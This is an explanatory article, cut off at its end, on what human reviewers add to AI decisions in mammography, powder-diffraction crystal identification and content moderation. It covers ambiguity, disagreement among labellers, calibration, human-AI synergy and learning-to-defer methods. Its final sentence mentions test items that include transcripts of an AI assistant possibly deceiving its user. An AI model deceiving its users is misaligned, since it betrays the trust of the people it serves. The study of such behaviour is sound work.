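# Human review of AI in medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and content moderation: what it adds when cases are ambiguous

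## What does a human in the loop do, and what makes a case ambiguous?

A human in the loop is a person who labels, corrects, reviews or decides some of the cases that an artificial intelligence (AI) system handles. For example, a radiologist reads a breast X-ray alongside a program's marks, a chemist checks the crystal structure that an automated laboratory has reported, and a moderator rules on a social media post that a classifier has referred. The argument for involving people rests largely on ambiguous cases, meaning those where competent people disagree or the available evidence does not settle the answer.

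A mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, may show a faint density, which is a patch slightly whiter than the tissue around it. The patch could be an early tumour or normal tissue that overlaps in the flat image. It may not be possible to tell which from the image alone, but it may be possible with another X-ray view, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy (a tissue sample examined under a microscope).

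A chemist faces a similar problem when she wants to know what has formed in a furnace. She grinds the product to powder, directs X-rays at it and compares the peaks in its diffraction pattern with those of known crystals. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that automates this comparison and describes a sample from a reaction of chromium and manganese oxides at 1,100 °C. Two crystals fitted the sample's pattern, MnCr₂O₄ and CrMn₁.₅O₄. They have the same type of structure, the two metals scatter X-rays almost alike, and the crystals' repeating units measure 8.435 and 8.479 ångströms along an edge (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The fitted value for the sample was 8.454, between the two.

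The third case is a post that repeats a slur to condemn whoever said it. Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested language models on pairs of texts that differ in this way (*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, 2024). In one pair, the first text asserts that Jews are born greedy, and the reply repeats the phrase while tracing it to medieval stereotypes. GPT-4, one of the best models of the time, misclassified 20% of such replies as hate speech.

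### Four sources of difficulty

The mammogram is ambiguous because it provides too little evidence. A radiologist who looks at the same image as the program has the same problem, and she adds something only if she brings more: last year's images, the patient's history, the authority to order a biopsy. The chemist is in a better position because she knows that her starting powders held equal amounts of manganese and chromium, which fits a composition midway between the two candidates. Dara lists every combination of crystals that fits well and leaves the choice to an expert or a further measurement. Posts can lack evidence too. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slur that its targets have reclaimed, which a reader can't judge without knowing who wrote the text.

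Other cases are ambiguous because people disagree about the standard, and more evidence does not resolve that disagreement. Khurana and colleagues give the example "I hate boomers". Everyone understands the sentence, but people differ on whether a generation can be a target of hate speech, a term with no agreed definition. A human reviewer can judge the case, but another equally qualified reviewer may reach the opposite judgement.

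Some cases are hard for a model because they are unlike its training data. A person may find them easy, as most readers would find the post condemning a slur, so they are not always ambiguous in the strict sense. Dara, a program that searches a library of reference crystals, has a closely analogous problem. On 20 samples from an automated laboratory, a human expert accounted for every peak in 16 patterns and Dara did so in 15. Both failed in the same way on four patterns, possibly because the samples contained crystals missing from the databases. The expert had access to Dara's suggestions, so the similarity between their results is weaker evidence than it looks. When the expert's references also lack the necessary information, passing the case to a person does not by itself help.

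The last source of ambiguity is an underspecified question. The quoted slur gets a different answer depending on whether the platform wants to know if a post contains a slur or if it attacks someone. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) traces some apparent subjectivity to instructions that leave labellers to work out the intent, which they do differently. Sometimes the designers want that latitude, though they seldom say so.

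A dispute in materials science shows how the word "new" can be ambiguous. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, recount how Szymanski and colleagues reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none was new; many were probably known compounds in which elements are mixed across positions that the prediction had kept separate. In a correction, Szymanski and colleagues revised the count to 36 of 57 and explained that "new" meant new to their prediction platform and that they counted partly disordered versions as successes. The dispute was partly about evidence, because a chemist can judge disorder from a powder pattern only by fitting both an ordered and a disordered model, and partly about what counted as new and as a success.

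Researchers name these sources inconsistently. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They use "ambiguity" only for incomplete instructions, "impossibility" for data that lack the information needed to answer, and "subjectivity" for questions whose answers depend on the labeller's values. They also separate all three from plain error, which can account for some of the disagreement between labellers. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators initially gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their disagreements. Once they had corrected slips and set aside answers that were different but compatible, agreement reached at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement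 was subjective.

The source of ambiguity can affect which remedy helps. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the toxicity of online comments, and measured each rater's uncertainty separately from disagreement between raters. For the tenth of comments that left individuals most unsure, adding context cut that uncertainty by 25.7%. For the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines developed through group deliberation cut the disagreement by 11.2%. Adding context to all comments, however, raised disagreement by 3.54%. The gains from matching remedy to source were modest, and in a simulation they lost statistical significance once the researchers counted the comments that needed no remedy. Still, the results suggest that "send it to a human" should not be treated as a single remedy.

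### Where people enter

People can enter at five points in the life of a system:

- Labelling. People attach answers to examples, and the model learns from them. In active learning the model picks which examples they label next, usually those it is least sure of.
- Correcting during training. People look at what the model produces and mark errors, rank alternatives or supply rules, and developers use this to adjust the model.
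- Reviewing before a decision. A person sees the model's output on a case and then decides, or decides first and compares afterwards.
- Taking deferred cases. The model settles some cases itself and passes others to a person, by rules that a later section explains.
- Hearing appeals. The decision has already taken effect, and someone who objects to it asks for a person to look again.

Labels and training corrections change the model, so one mistaken instruction can affect every later case. A review, a deferral or an appeal changes a single decision, unless the developer feeds the outcome back into training. Appeals can correct wrongful removals because the post's author has a reason to complain, but a harmful post that stays up reaches a reviewer only if another reader reports it.

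Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the word "loop" fits only training, where human feedback returns to the model and changes it. Deployed systems mostly apply what a model has already learned, and a training loop was never a way to supervise them. It is therefore useful to ask whether any "human in the loop" is teaching the model or checking its decisions and, if checking, whether the person ever changes anything.

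### Who has the last word

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, a paper at the AAAI-25 conference, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "human in the loop" is used for two opposite arrangements. They define a human-in-the-loop system as one in which the AI decides and people supply input. For example, a person flags an unsuitable video, and a recommender program uses that feedback when it chooses what to show. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person decides and the AI assists. Their example is a physician who could treat patients without the program. She prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury to a patient with diabetes, and the program alerts her to the diabetes. She may keep the prescription because the pain is acute, or change it because she hadn't known about the condition.

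The main difference is whether the AI or a person controls the decision, and this affects both the sources of error and how the system should be evaluated. When the AI decides, bias enters through historical data and through advice from experts, some of whom may give bad advice on purpose. When a person decides, they can also introduce errors by misinterpreting the AI's output or by accepting its answer against the evidence (automation bias, which a later section covers). Accuracy figures for the model capture much of the performance of a system that runs on its own, but much less of a physician's performance, because patients care about whether they get better.

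The boundary is less clear than the two examples suggest. Natarajan and colleagues place fraud detection on the automated side, with the AI flagging transactions and people confirming them. But if a person confirms every flag, it is hard to say that the AI decides. A screening service could also use both arrangements at once, with a program clearing the lowest-risk mammograms alone and radiologists reading the others with its help. People commonly use "human in the loop" for all of these arrangements. This vagueness also has legal consequences. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the European Union's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", which gives an organisation a reason to put a person somewhere in the process.

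### Measuring what the person adds

Judging whether a decision is accurate requires an answer to compare it with. In medicine that answer is the reference standard, such as a biopsy result. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* describes the typical design, in which patients undergo both the test under study and the reference standard within a defined period, and researchers compare the results.

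Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have cancer. A program flags 8 of the 10, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 80%. It clears 891 of the 990 healthy women, so its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, is 90%. The other 99 healthy women get a false alarm. The program's overall accuracy is 89.9%, yet a program that never flagged anyone would score 99%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when the condition is rare. Sensitivity and specificity also trade off, because a program or a radiologist can catch more cancers by flagging more women, but this also produces more false alarms.

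The reference standard for contested cases is often a majority vote. If five moderators split three to two on a post, a model that matches the majority counts as correct, and its score does not show the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues stress that even a unanimous label can be invalid, since five people can misread the same vague instruction in the same way.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, it is calibrated at that level if 80 are correct and overconfident if only 60 are. A calibrated model isn't necessarily a good one, since someone who guesses coin tosses at 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Where no single right answer exists, Khurana and colleagues propose calibrating to people's opinions, so that a post 60% of people consider hateful gets a score of 60%.

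Two further terms compare people, machines and combinations of them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, speak of augmentation when the human with AI does better than the human alone, and of synergy when the human with AI does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. They illustrate the gap with two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who showed participants an AI's prediction for each item and let them decide:

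| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes, 14 points | No, 4 points below the AI |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes, 9 points | Yes, 9 points above the human |

Without the "AI alone" column, the hotel reviews would look like the greater success, with a gain of 14 points against 9. Only that column shows that participants would have done better by accepting every prediction without reading the review. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that a person who simply follows a more accurate AI will improve, and that this improvement is no reason to keep the person. A study without an AI-alone arm can therefore show augmentation but never synergy, however large the gain or the sample.

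On a fixed set of cases, the accuracy of a human working with an AI equals the AI's accuracy alone, plus the share of cases in which the person corrects a wrong answer, minus the share in which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The net change was plus 17 percentage points for the birds and minus 4 for the hotel reviews. Reviewers who change 5% of a system's decisions can therefore raise or lower its accuracy by at most 5 points.

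The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion drawn from a whole literature. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied so widely that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular clinic or on a particular platform. Few later experiments allow the second comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 results on generative AI, of which only 171 included a measurement of the AI alone.

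Measuring augmentation is still useful where law or ethics requires a person to make the decision, because it shows whether the AI helps that person.

### The claim under test

Wilson and colleagues found that online sources so often say a human in the loop guarantees oversight and better performance that the claim dominates AI-generated search summaries on the subject. A fuller version of the claim is that human involvement improves accuracy, transparency and agreement with what people expect, and each of these needs its own evidence. Showing that accuracy improves requires a reference standard and, if the claim is that the person improves on the machine, an AI-alone arm. Showing that transparency improves requires some sign that an outsider can find out why a decision was reached and check it, which a reviewer's signature does not provide. Showing that decisions agree better with expectations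 requires asking people what they expect and reporting which people were asked.

The averages above do not refute the first part, because the experiments behind them may not have given people a fair chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports a reanalysis of all 74 papers in the 2024 review. Most of the experiments lacked features that help participants learn this, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Experiments that gave this feedback showed somewhat higher synergy, but the finding is tentative because it compares different experiments, none of which varied the feedback.

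## Why do models fail on ambiguous and specialised cases?

Models fail on these cases for four reasons, which often occur together. The labels a model learns from don't show how much people disagreed. Its training data contain few examples of rare or local cases. The model never receives the fact that would settle the case. Its confidence also stays high when the evidence is weak. Human reviewers share some of these weaknesses, so a drop in a model's accuracy on hard cases does not show that a person would do better.

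### Labels that hide disagreement

Most classifiers learn from one answer per example. In content moderation, for example, several people label a post, and the developer keeps only the majority's answer and trains the model to match it. A post that six of ten raters called toxic therefore gets the same label as one that all ten called toxic. Developers usually label test sets the same way.

Suppose ten people rate 100 posts, agree fully on 80 and split 6 to 4 on the other 20. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100% against the majority labels. But if we pick a rater at random for each post, the model matches that person on all 80 clear posts and, on average, 60% of the 20 contested ones, for a score of 92%. The missing 8 points come from raters who disagree with the majority. No model that gives one answer per post can recover them, because switching to the minority's answer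 on a contested post lowers the match from 60% to 40%.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured this gap on real data. Because raters also contradict themselves, the researchers first used repeated questions to estimate how often a person's answer differs from their "primary label", the answer that person would give most of the time. They then compared a classifier's decision with each rater's primary label instead of with the majority label.

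Jigsaw, a Google unit, reported a score of 0.95 for models that detect toxic comments, on a scale (ROC AUC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the adjustment, a hypothetical classifier that predicted every majority label correctly would reach only 0.73, a ceiling imposed by the raters' disagreement. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) gives adjusted figures of 62% accuracy for misinformation and 0.79 for pornography. The adjustment changed little for tasks such as recognising objects in photos, where people mostly agree. A better model than those of 2021 would face the same ceiling on the same labels.

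In dermatology, reducing several doctors' opinions to one correct answer can discard a diagnosis of cancer. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied programs that choose among 419 skin conditions from three photos taken with consumer cameras. Several dermatologists had each ranked possible diagnoses for every case. Earlier work merged these lists by giving a first choice a weight of 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3, with ties sharing the weight. The condition with the highest total was treated as the correct answer.

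In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma as a possible diagnosis, and four listed haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. Haemangioma ranked higher on the lists, so its weights total 2.83 against 2.33 for melanoma, and melanoma is left out of the reference standard.

Stutz and colleagues replaced the single answer with a range of plausible ones. They treated the lists as evidence of how likely each condition was, drew 1,000 sets of probabilities consistent with that evidence, and scored each program against the most likely condition in each set. In the melanoma case, a program whose three suggestions omitted melanoma was right in 52% or 70% of the sets, depending on the statistical model. A program that suggested both conditions was right in at least 99%.

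In at least a quarter of the test cases, no condition was clearly the most plausible, and a program's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. These figures depend on how much the dermatologists are trusted, which the researchers had to assume; with unlimited trust, the variation in accuracy disappears. When programs also had to name the second and third most plausible conditions, their scores fell steeply and their ranking changed. A developer who tests against a single label per case may therefore choose the wrong program.

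### Rare and local cases

Training reduces the average error over all examples, and a rare case has little effect on that average. A program trained on only a few photos of a rare disease also has trouble distinguishing signs of the disease from incidental features of those photos, such as the lighting. Even 10,000 photos divided equally among 419 skin conditions would leave only about 24 for each, and in practice some conditions are rarer than others.

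Cases that are common in one place can also be rare in the training data. Gordon and colleagues cite research showing that definitions of hate speech vary significantly by country, so a model trained on labels from one country may apply the wrong rule in another. At the extreme, the data contain no examples at all, as with the crystals missing from Dara's reference library.

Rare cases are hard to test on, too. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three radiologists and four language models on 500 chest X-rays. The reference standard was the majority answer of five other radiologists, who had marked each of nine findings as present or absent. All five agreed on whether the heart was enlarged in 162 X-rays, but only about six of those showed an enlarged heart.

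For those 162, Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.35 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. The three radiologists averaged 0.70, but the size of their lead is uncertain because it is based on about six positive X-rays.

Low prevalence also lowers people's scores. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that if 1% of X-rays show a finding and a reader matches the majority 90% of the time, only 8% of the reader's positive findings will be correct. The result is the same whether the reader is a radiologist or a program.

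### Context that never reaches the model

If two patients have identical photos but different diseases, a program that sees only the photo must give both the same answer. The best it can do is name the more common disease. If that is right for 70% of such patients, no program or doctor using only the photo can exceed 70% accuracy on them. More training photos help a program get closer to that limit but don't raise it.

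To raise the limit on a model's accuracy in these cases, someone has to supply the missing fact. For the patient, that might be a history of rapid growth or a biopsy result. For the reclaimed slur it was the author's identity, and for the chemist it was the starting powders.

Missing information seems to explain much of the disagreement in Stutz and colleagues' data. They showed two American dermatologists some of the least certain cases and asked why the labellers had disagreed. The two blamed missing information or inconclusive images in most cases, and mistakes by the labellers in only a few. This was an informal exercise with two people, but it fits the results of a study of photographs taken by patients. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), all three reviewing dermatologists considered the images good enough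 to grade in only 318 of the 716 initial cases.

Language models' accuracy also depends on how much information they receive. Rao and colleagues tested 21 of them on 29 written patient cases, revealing each case in stages. According to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, most of the models became more accurate when given laboratory results and imaging as well as text.

### Confidence that outruns the evidence

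Training labels can make a classifier overconfident. Training commonly penalises a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the recorded label. If that label is "toxic", the penalty is 0.51 for a model that assigned it 60% and 0.01 for one that assigned it 99%. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty even on a post that split the raters 6 to 4, provided the model can distinguish that post from similar ones with the opposite label.

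If the developer had recorded the split, the penalty would be −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.6, so the model would learn to report 60%. This matters for systems that pass a case to a person when the model's confidence is low (see the next section).

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes adjusting a model's confidence to the spread of labels, and reports better calibration on a set of about 25,000 skin images. But the researchers had to simulate the nine dermatologists for each image. The simulated errors depended on the disease and not on the photo, so the experiment can't show whether the method recognises when a particular photo is ambiguous.

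A large language model (LLM), which learns from text and then follows written instructions, can be overconfident for other reasons. One way to examine this is with script concordance tests, which Fournier, Demeester and Charlin describe in *Script Concordance Tests* (2008) as a tool for assessing clinical reasoning in ambiguous or uncertain situations.

A question might describe a patient with chest pain and a suspected heart attack, then add that pressing on the ribs makes the pain worse. The person taking the test marks on a scale how much more or less likely this makes a heart attack. A panel of experts has answered the same question. In the usual scoring, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit and less popular answers earn partial credit, which keeps some of the disagreement that a majority label discards.

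McCoy and colleagues gave such tests to LLMs and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from 10 international datasets. Nine of the datasets had not been released before, which should make it less likely that the models had seen the answers. The study compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished that training.

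GPT-4o scored highest of the four models in the preprint, at 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 58.8%, o1-preview at 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 54.4%. The models matched or beat students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. OpenAI built o1-preview to reason step by step before answering, but it scored lower than GPT-4o here, although it scored higher on other medical benchmarks.

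AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' poor results to overconfidence. ICT&health reports McCoy's view that advanced models often misjudge uncertainty, give trivial details too much weight and fail to change their conclusions when the facts about a patient change. Some tuning meant to make models more helpful had increased their overconfidence.

The 2026 study by Rao and colleagues included newer models, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, but used a different test. It combined accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning into one score, which ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. HealthDay (2026) reports that accuracy was high on the final diagnosis but poorer on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could still explain the symptoms. That list matters most while the case remains open. According to Epocrates,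 reasoning models did better than earlier ones but still had this weakness.

Models available in 2025 therefore still had difficulty with open cases, although the gap had narrowed. A combined accuracy score can't show whether those models still shift a judgement too much or too little when a new fact arrives.

### Would a person do better?

If 60% of experts choose the majority answer on a certain kind of case, another expert with the same training should match the majority about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Using this simple model, Elangovan and colleagues calculate that an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 such cases. If 90% of experts agree on each case, the chance is 99%.

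The chest X-rays came close to this prediction. Where the panel of five was unanimous, the three other radiologists averaged 95% accuracy. Where it split 3 to 2, they averaged 63%. The models' accuracy fell too, as three of the findings show:

| Finding | Panel vote | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
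| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

In five of the six comparisons, the radiologists' lead over the models was larger on unanimous cases than on split ones. The clearest example is support devices, where radiologists almost never missed the panel's answer on the 345 unanimous X-rays, while both models got more than a quarter wrong. If this pattern holds generally, a hospital that sends radiologists only the contested X-rays would use their judgment where their measured advantage is smallest.

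That conclusion needs care because the reference standard is itself a vote. A radiologist who disagrees with a 3–2 majority may be right about the patient, and a CT scan might prove it. The near-tie between models and radiologists on split cases is therefore poor evidence that the models are as good. Split cases were also an unreliable way to rank the models. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on those cases, while Gemini 3 was ahead on unanimous ones.

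Suppose a platform hands the 20 contested posts out of the 100 to a reviewer who shares the raters' range of opinions and knows nothing more about the posts. She gives the majority answer 60% of the time, so she matches a randomly chosen rater in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of contested posts. The overall match falls from 92% to 90.4%. She would need extra information, better judgement or special authority to justify handing her the posts.

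In studies, doctors do not consistently outperform models either. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, describes an emergency department experiment in which a model scored 67% at triage, when doctors know least about the patient, while two attending physicians scored 50% to 55%. By admission, when the full workup was available, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

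In a study by Anriot and colleagues, reported in The ASCO Post, 652 physicians worked on a bank of 1,117 skin cases, each with the patient's details, the history of the lesion and both ordinary and magnified photos. The AI outperformed less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists. Sending difficult moles to a doctor could therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the doctor's expertise.

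### Errors that data can cure and disagreement that remains

More examples can help a model recognise a rare disease, a biopsy can supply information that a photo lacks, and more labellers can reduce the effect of individual mistakes. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) reports that, in the dermatology data Stutz and colleagues used, two randomly chosen dermatologists gave the same primary diagnosis 58% of the time, while two panels of three did so 71% of the time. Even a program that copied one panel perfectly would therefore score only 71% against the other.

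Much of the disagreement over toxic posts remains even when people label carefully. Gordon and colleagues' 0.73 ceiling already excludes labellers' estimated slips, so the remaining disagreement is mostly settled opinion. They cite a study in which giving labellers a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement, and another in which expert moderators of one Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. In a set of 24,000 tweets, a majority of labellers called 5% hate speech, but all of them did so for only 1.3%.

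A stricter definition may also hide disagreement between labellers without resolving it. Stanford HAI notes that people given precise definitions may suppress their own views to give the "right" answer. A model trained on their labels would score better, but users would object to its decisions as often as before. The platform would still have to choose whose judgement counts, which a later section discusses.

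In medicine, some cases remain ambiguous even after a biopsy. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), an expert panel of pathologists diagnosed 792 suspected melanomas and other pigmented growths and agreed completely on 53.5% of them. Among 73 non-invasive melanomas, the early form that has not yet spread into deeper skin, they agreed completely on only 10. The researchers suggest that using at least two pathologists, or a virtual panel, may make such diagnoses more consistent, though the shared answer could still be wrong.

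## How can a system decide which cases to give to a person?

A person improves a system's results only on cases where they are more likely than the model to be right, and the system has to pick those cases before anyone knows the answer. Researchers call this deferral, or escalation in papers on moderation. The simplest methods defer when the model's confidence is low. More complex methods also estimate how likely the person is to be right, which is harder.

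### Weighing an error against a review

The basic rule goes back to Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, a paper on pattern-recognition programs that may decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that Chow assigned one penalty to wrong answers and another to refusals. The expected penalty is lowest if the program refuses whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for refusing.

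Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 and a review counts as a loss of 5. If the model has a probability *e* of being wrong, its answer has an average loss of 100*e*. The program should defer to a person when 100*e* is greater than 5, that is, when the risk of error is above 5%.

This version treats the cost of refusing as fixed, but reviewers make mistakes too. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let the cost of deferring include both the price of the review and the person's errors. If the reviewer has a probability *h* of being wrong, the system should defer when

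100*e* > 5 + 100*h*, or *e* > 0.05 + *h*.

If the reviewer errs on 10% of such cases, deferral costs 5 + 10 = 15, so the model should keep cases where its own risk of error is below 15%. If she errs on 30%, the threshold rises to 35%. A system that still used the 5% threshold when the reviewer errs on 30% would send her a case with a 6% risk and raise its expected cost from 6 to 35.

Under this rule, the model keeps cases that are hard for both it and people. When a panel split 3 to 2 over whether an X-ray showed an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 disagreed with the majority 37% of the time, and the radiologists did so 34% of the time. At the prices above, keeping such a case costs 37 and deferring it costs 39, because the radiologists' time costs more than their slightly lower disagreement rate saves.

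The two kinds of error may also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a missed tumour counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 10 and a review as 5, and the reviewer is always right. If a program clears a mammogram that has a 6% chance of showing cancer, the expected loss is 6, so a review is worthwhile. If it flags a mammogram that has a 40% chance of being healthy, the expected loss is 4, so a review is not. The program should therefore send the first case to the reviewer and decide the second itself, although it is far more likely to be wrong about the second.

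### Confidence thresholds

In selective prediction, the system keeps the cases on which the model's confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. The designers can derive the threshold from costs, as above, or from the number of cases that staff can review. A platform that receives 1,000 posts a day and has staff to read 100 can send them the 100 on which the model's confidence is lowest.

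A threshold set by weighing the harm of errors against the burden of review requires calibration, meaning that the model's confidence must match how often it is right. If a model assigns 95% confidence to cases where it is right only 80% of the time, a system that defers cases with more than a 15% risk of error will keep cases it should give to a person. Training on majority labels can cause this overconfidence on contested posts, as the previous section explained.

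Besides being calibrated, a model's confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property called discrimination. If a calibrated model reports 70% confidence on every case, any threshold either keeps all its answers or sends all of them to a person. A developer can often fix poor calibration by checking the model's confidence against known answers and adjusting the scores, but this cannot fix a complete lack of discrimination, because the scores contain no information about which answers are wrong.

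Selective prediction also ignores the reviewer's abilities. Suppose the model has a 20% risk of error on one post and the reviewer has a 30% risk, because the post depends on slang she doesn't know. On a second post, the model's risk is 12% and hers is 2%. A system that sends her every post on which the model's risk exceeds 15% will send her the first and keep the second. If an error counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 5, the expected loss is 35 + 12 = 47. Sending her the second post and keeping the first would reduce it to 20 + 7 = 27.

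### Learning where the person is right

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed "learning to defer", in which training takes account of the person who will receive the deferred cases. In the paper's experiments, such systems could be more accurate and less biased, even when the people receiving the cases were inconsistent or biased.

Mozannar and Sontag developed a training method that adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. For each training example, the method needs to know the right answer and whether the expert gave it. The training penalty is

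−log *p*(right answer) − log *p*(defer),

where the second term applies only if the expert was right. On examples the expert got wrong, training rewards only the right answer. On examples she got right, it also rewards deferral.

Suppose 60% of posts with a certain wording are attacks and 40% are harmless, and a moderator who knows the people posting judges 80% of these posts correctly. Training pushes the scores for "attack", "harmless" and "defer" towards the ratio 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.8, or 33%, 22% and 44% after scaling to add up to one. "Defer" has the highest score, so the system passes the post to the moderator. If the moderator were right only half the time, the scores would be 40%, 27% and 33%, and the system would answer "attack". Mozannar and Sontag prove that the rule that minimises this penalty defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.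 This result leaves out the cost of review, though the method can include it.

A developer could instead train one model to answer and another to predict when the expert is right, and then compare the two models' confidence. This can waste the first model's capacity. Suppose the expert is perfect on one group of cases and the model is too simple to fit both groups. If the developer trains the model on all the cases, it may be mediocre on both groups. Joint training lets it use its capacity on the group the expert handles badly. In 200 simulations of this kind, the joint method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average.

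The gain was smaller on real images. Mozannar and Sontag used small photos of ten kinds of object and simulated a reviewer by drawing from the labels that about 50 crowd workers had given each photo. The simulated reviewer alone was right on 95.2% of photos. In a related experiment, a neural network alone scored 90.5%. The jointly trained system reached 96.3%, while the system that compared separate confidences reached 95.1%, no better than the reviewer alone.

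The jointly trained system was more accurate but needed more human labour, since it deferred 48% of the photos and the other system deferred 21%. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the less accurate system is slightly cheaper, at 5.9 per photo compared with 6.1. The experiment did not include a cost for reviews, and a system trained with one might have deferred fewer photos.

Learning to defer does not reliably make a system fairer. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets and simulated reviewers to measure how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for an even-handed reviewer. Combining the two by comparing their confidences raised the gap to 0.449. With a reviewer who made more mistakes on the other tweets, the combination's gap fell to 0.151. Mozannar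 and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better on this measure. Auditing the classifier and the reviewer separately would therefore not show how fair the combination is.

### The data it needs, and what happens when things change

Learning to defer requires the expert's own answers to the training cases, in addition to the right answers used in ordinary training. For mammography, that means independent readings by the radiologists who will do the reviewing, along with biopsy results or follow-up. When expert answers are scarce, a developer can train a model on the available ones to predict the expert's mistakes, then use its predictions for the cases the expert hasn't answered. Mozannar and Sontag did this in the photo experiment, where they had human labels for only 5,000 of the 55,000 training images.

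Contested posts may have no independent right answer. If the majority vote of labellers is treated as the right answer, the system learns to send posts to reviewers who agree with the majority. A moderator who recognises a reclaimed slur that most labellers took for an attack would count as wrong, and the system would learn not to send her such posts.

The method also assumes that future cases and experts resemble those in the training data. Suppose the error rate in human review rises from 10% to 30% because the reviewer is tired or a new colleague has replaced her. The right threshold moves from 15% to 35%, but a system trained on her earlier work still defers a case with a 20% risk. The expected loss on that case is now 35, instead of the 20 it would be if the model decided. A new scanner or slang word can cause the opposite problem if the model's confidence remains high on unfamiliar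 cases, because the system then never sends them to a person.

These changes are hard to notice if reviewers see only the cases the model defers, because the system then collects no evidence about how reviewers would have done on the rest. Sending them a small random sample of the cases the model would normally keep would provide some of that evidence.

Researchers are working on parts of this problem. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) concerns systems that keep learning as their experts vary. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods for controlling each expert's workload and for handling missing expert answers and data whose patterns shift over time.

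### A test with many kinds of question

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, factual questions that require a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

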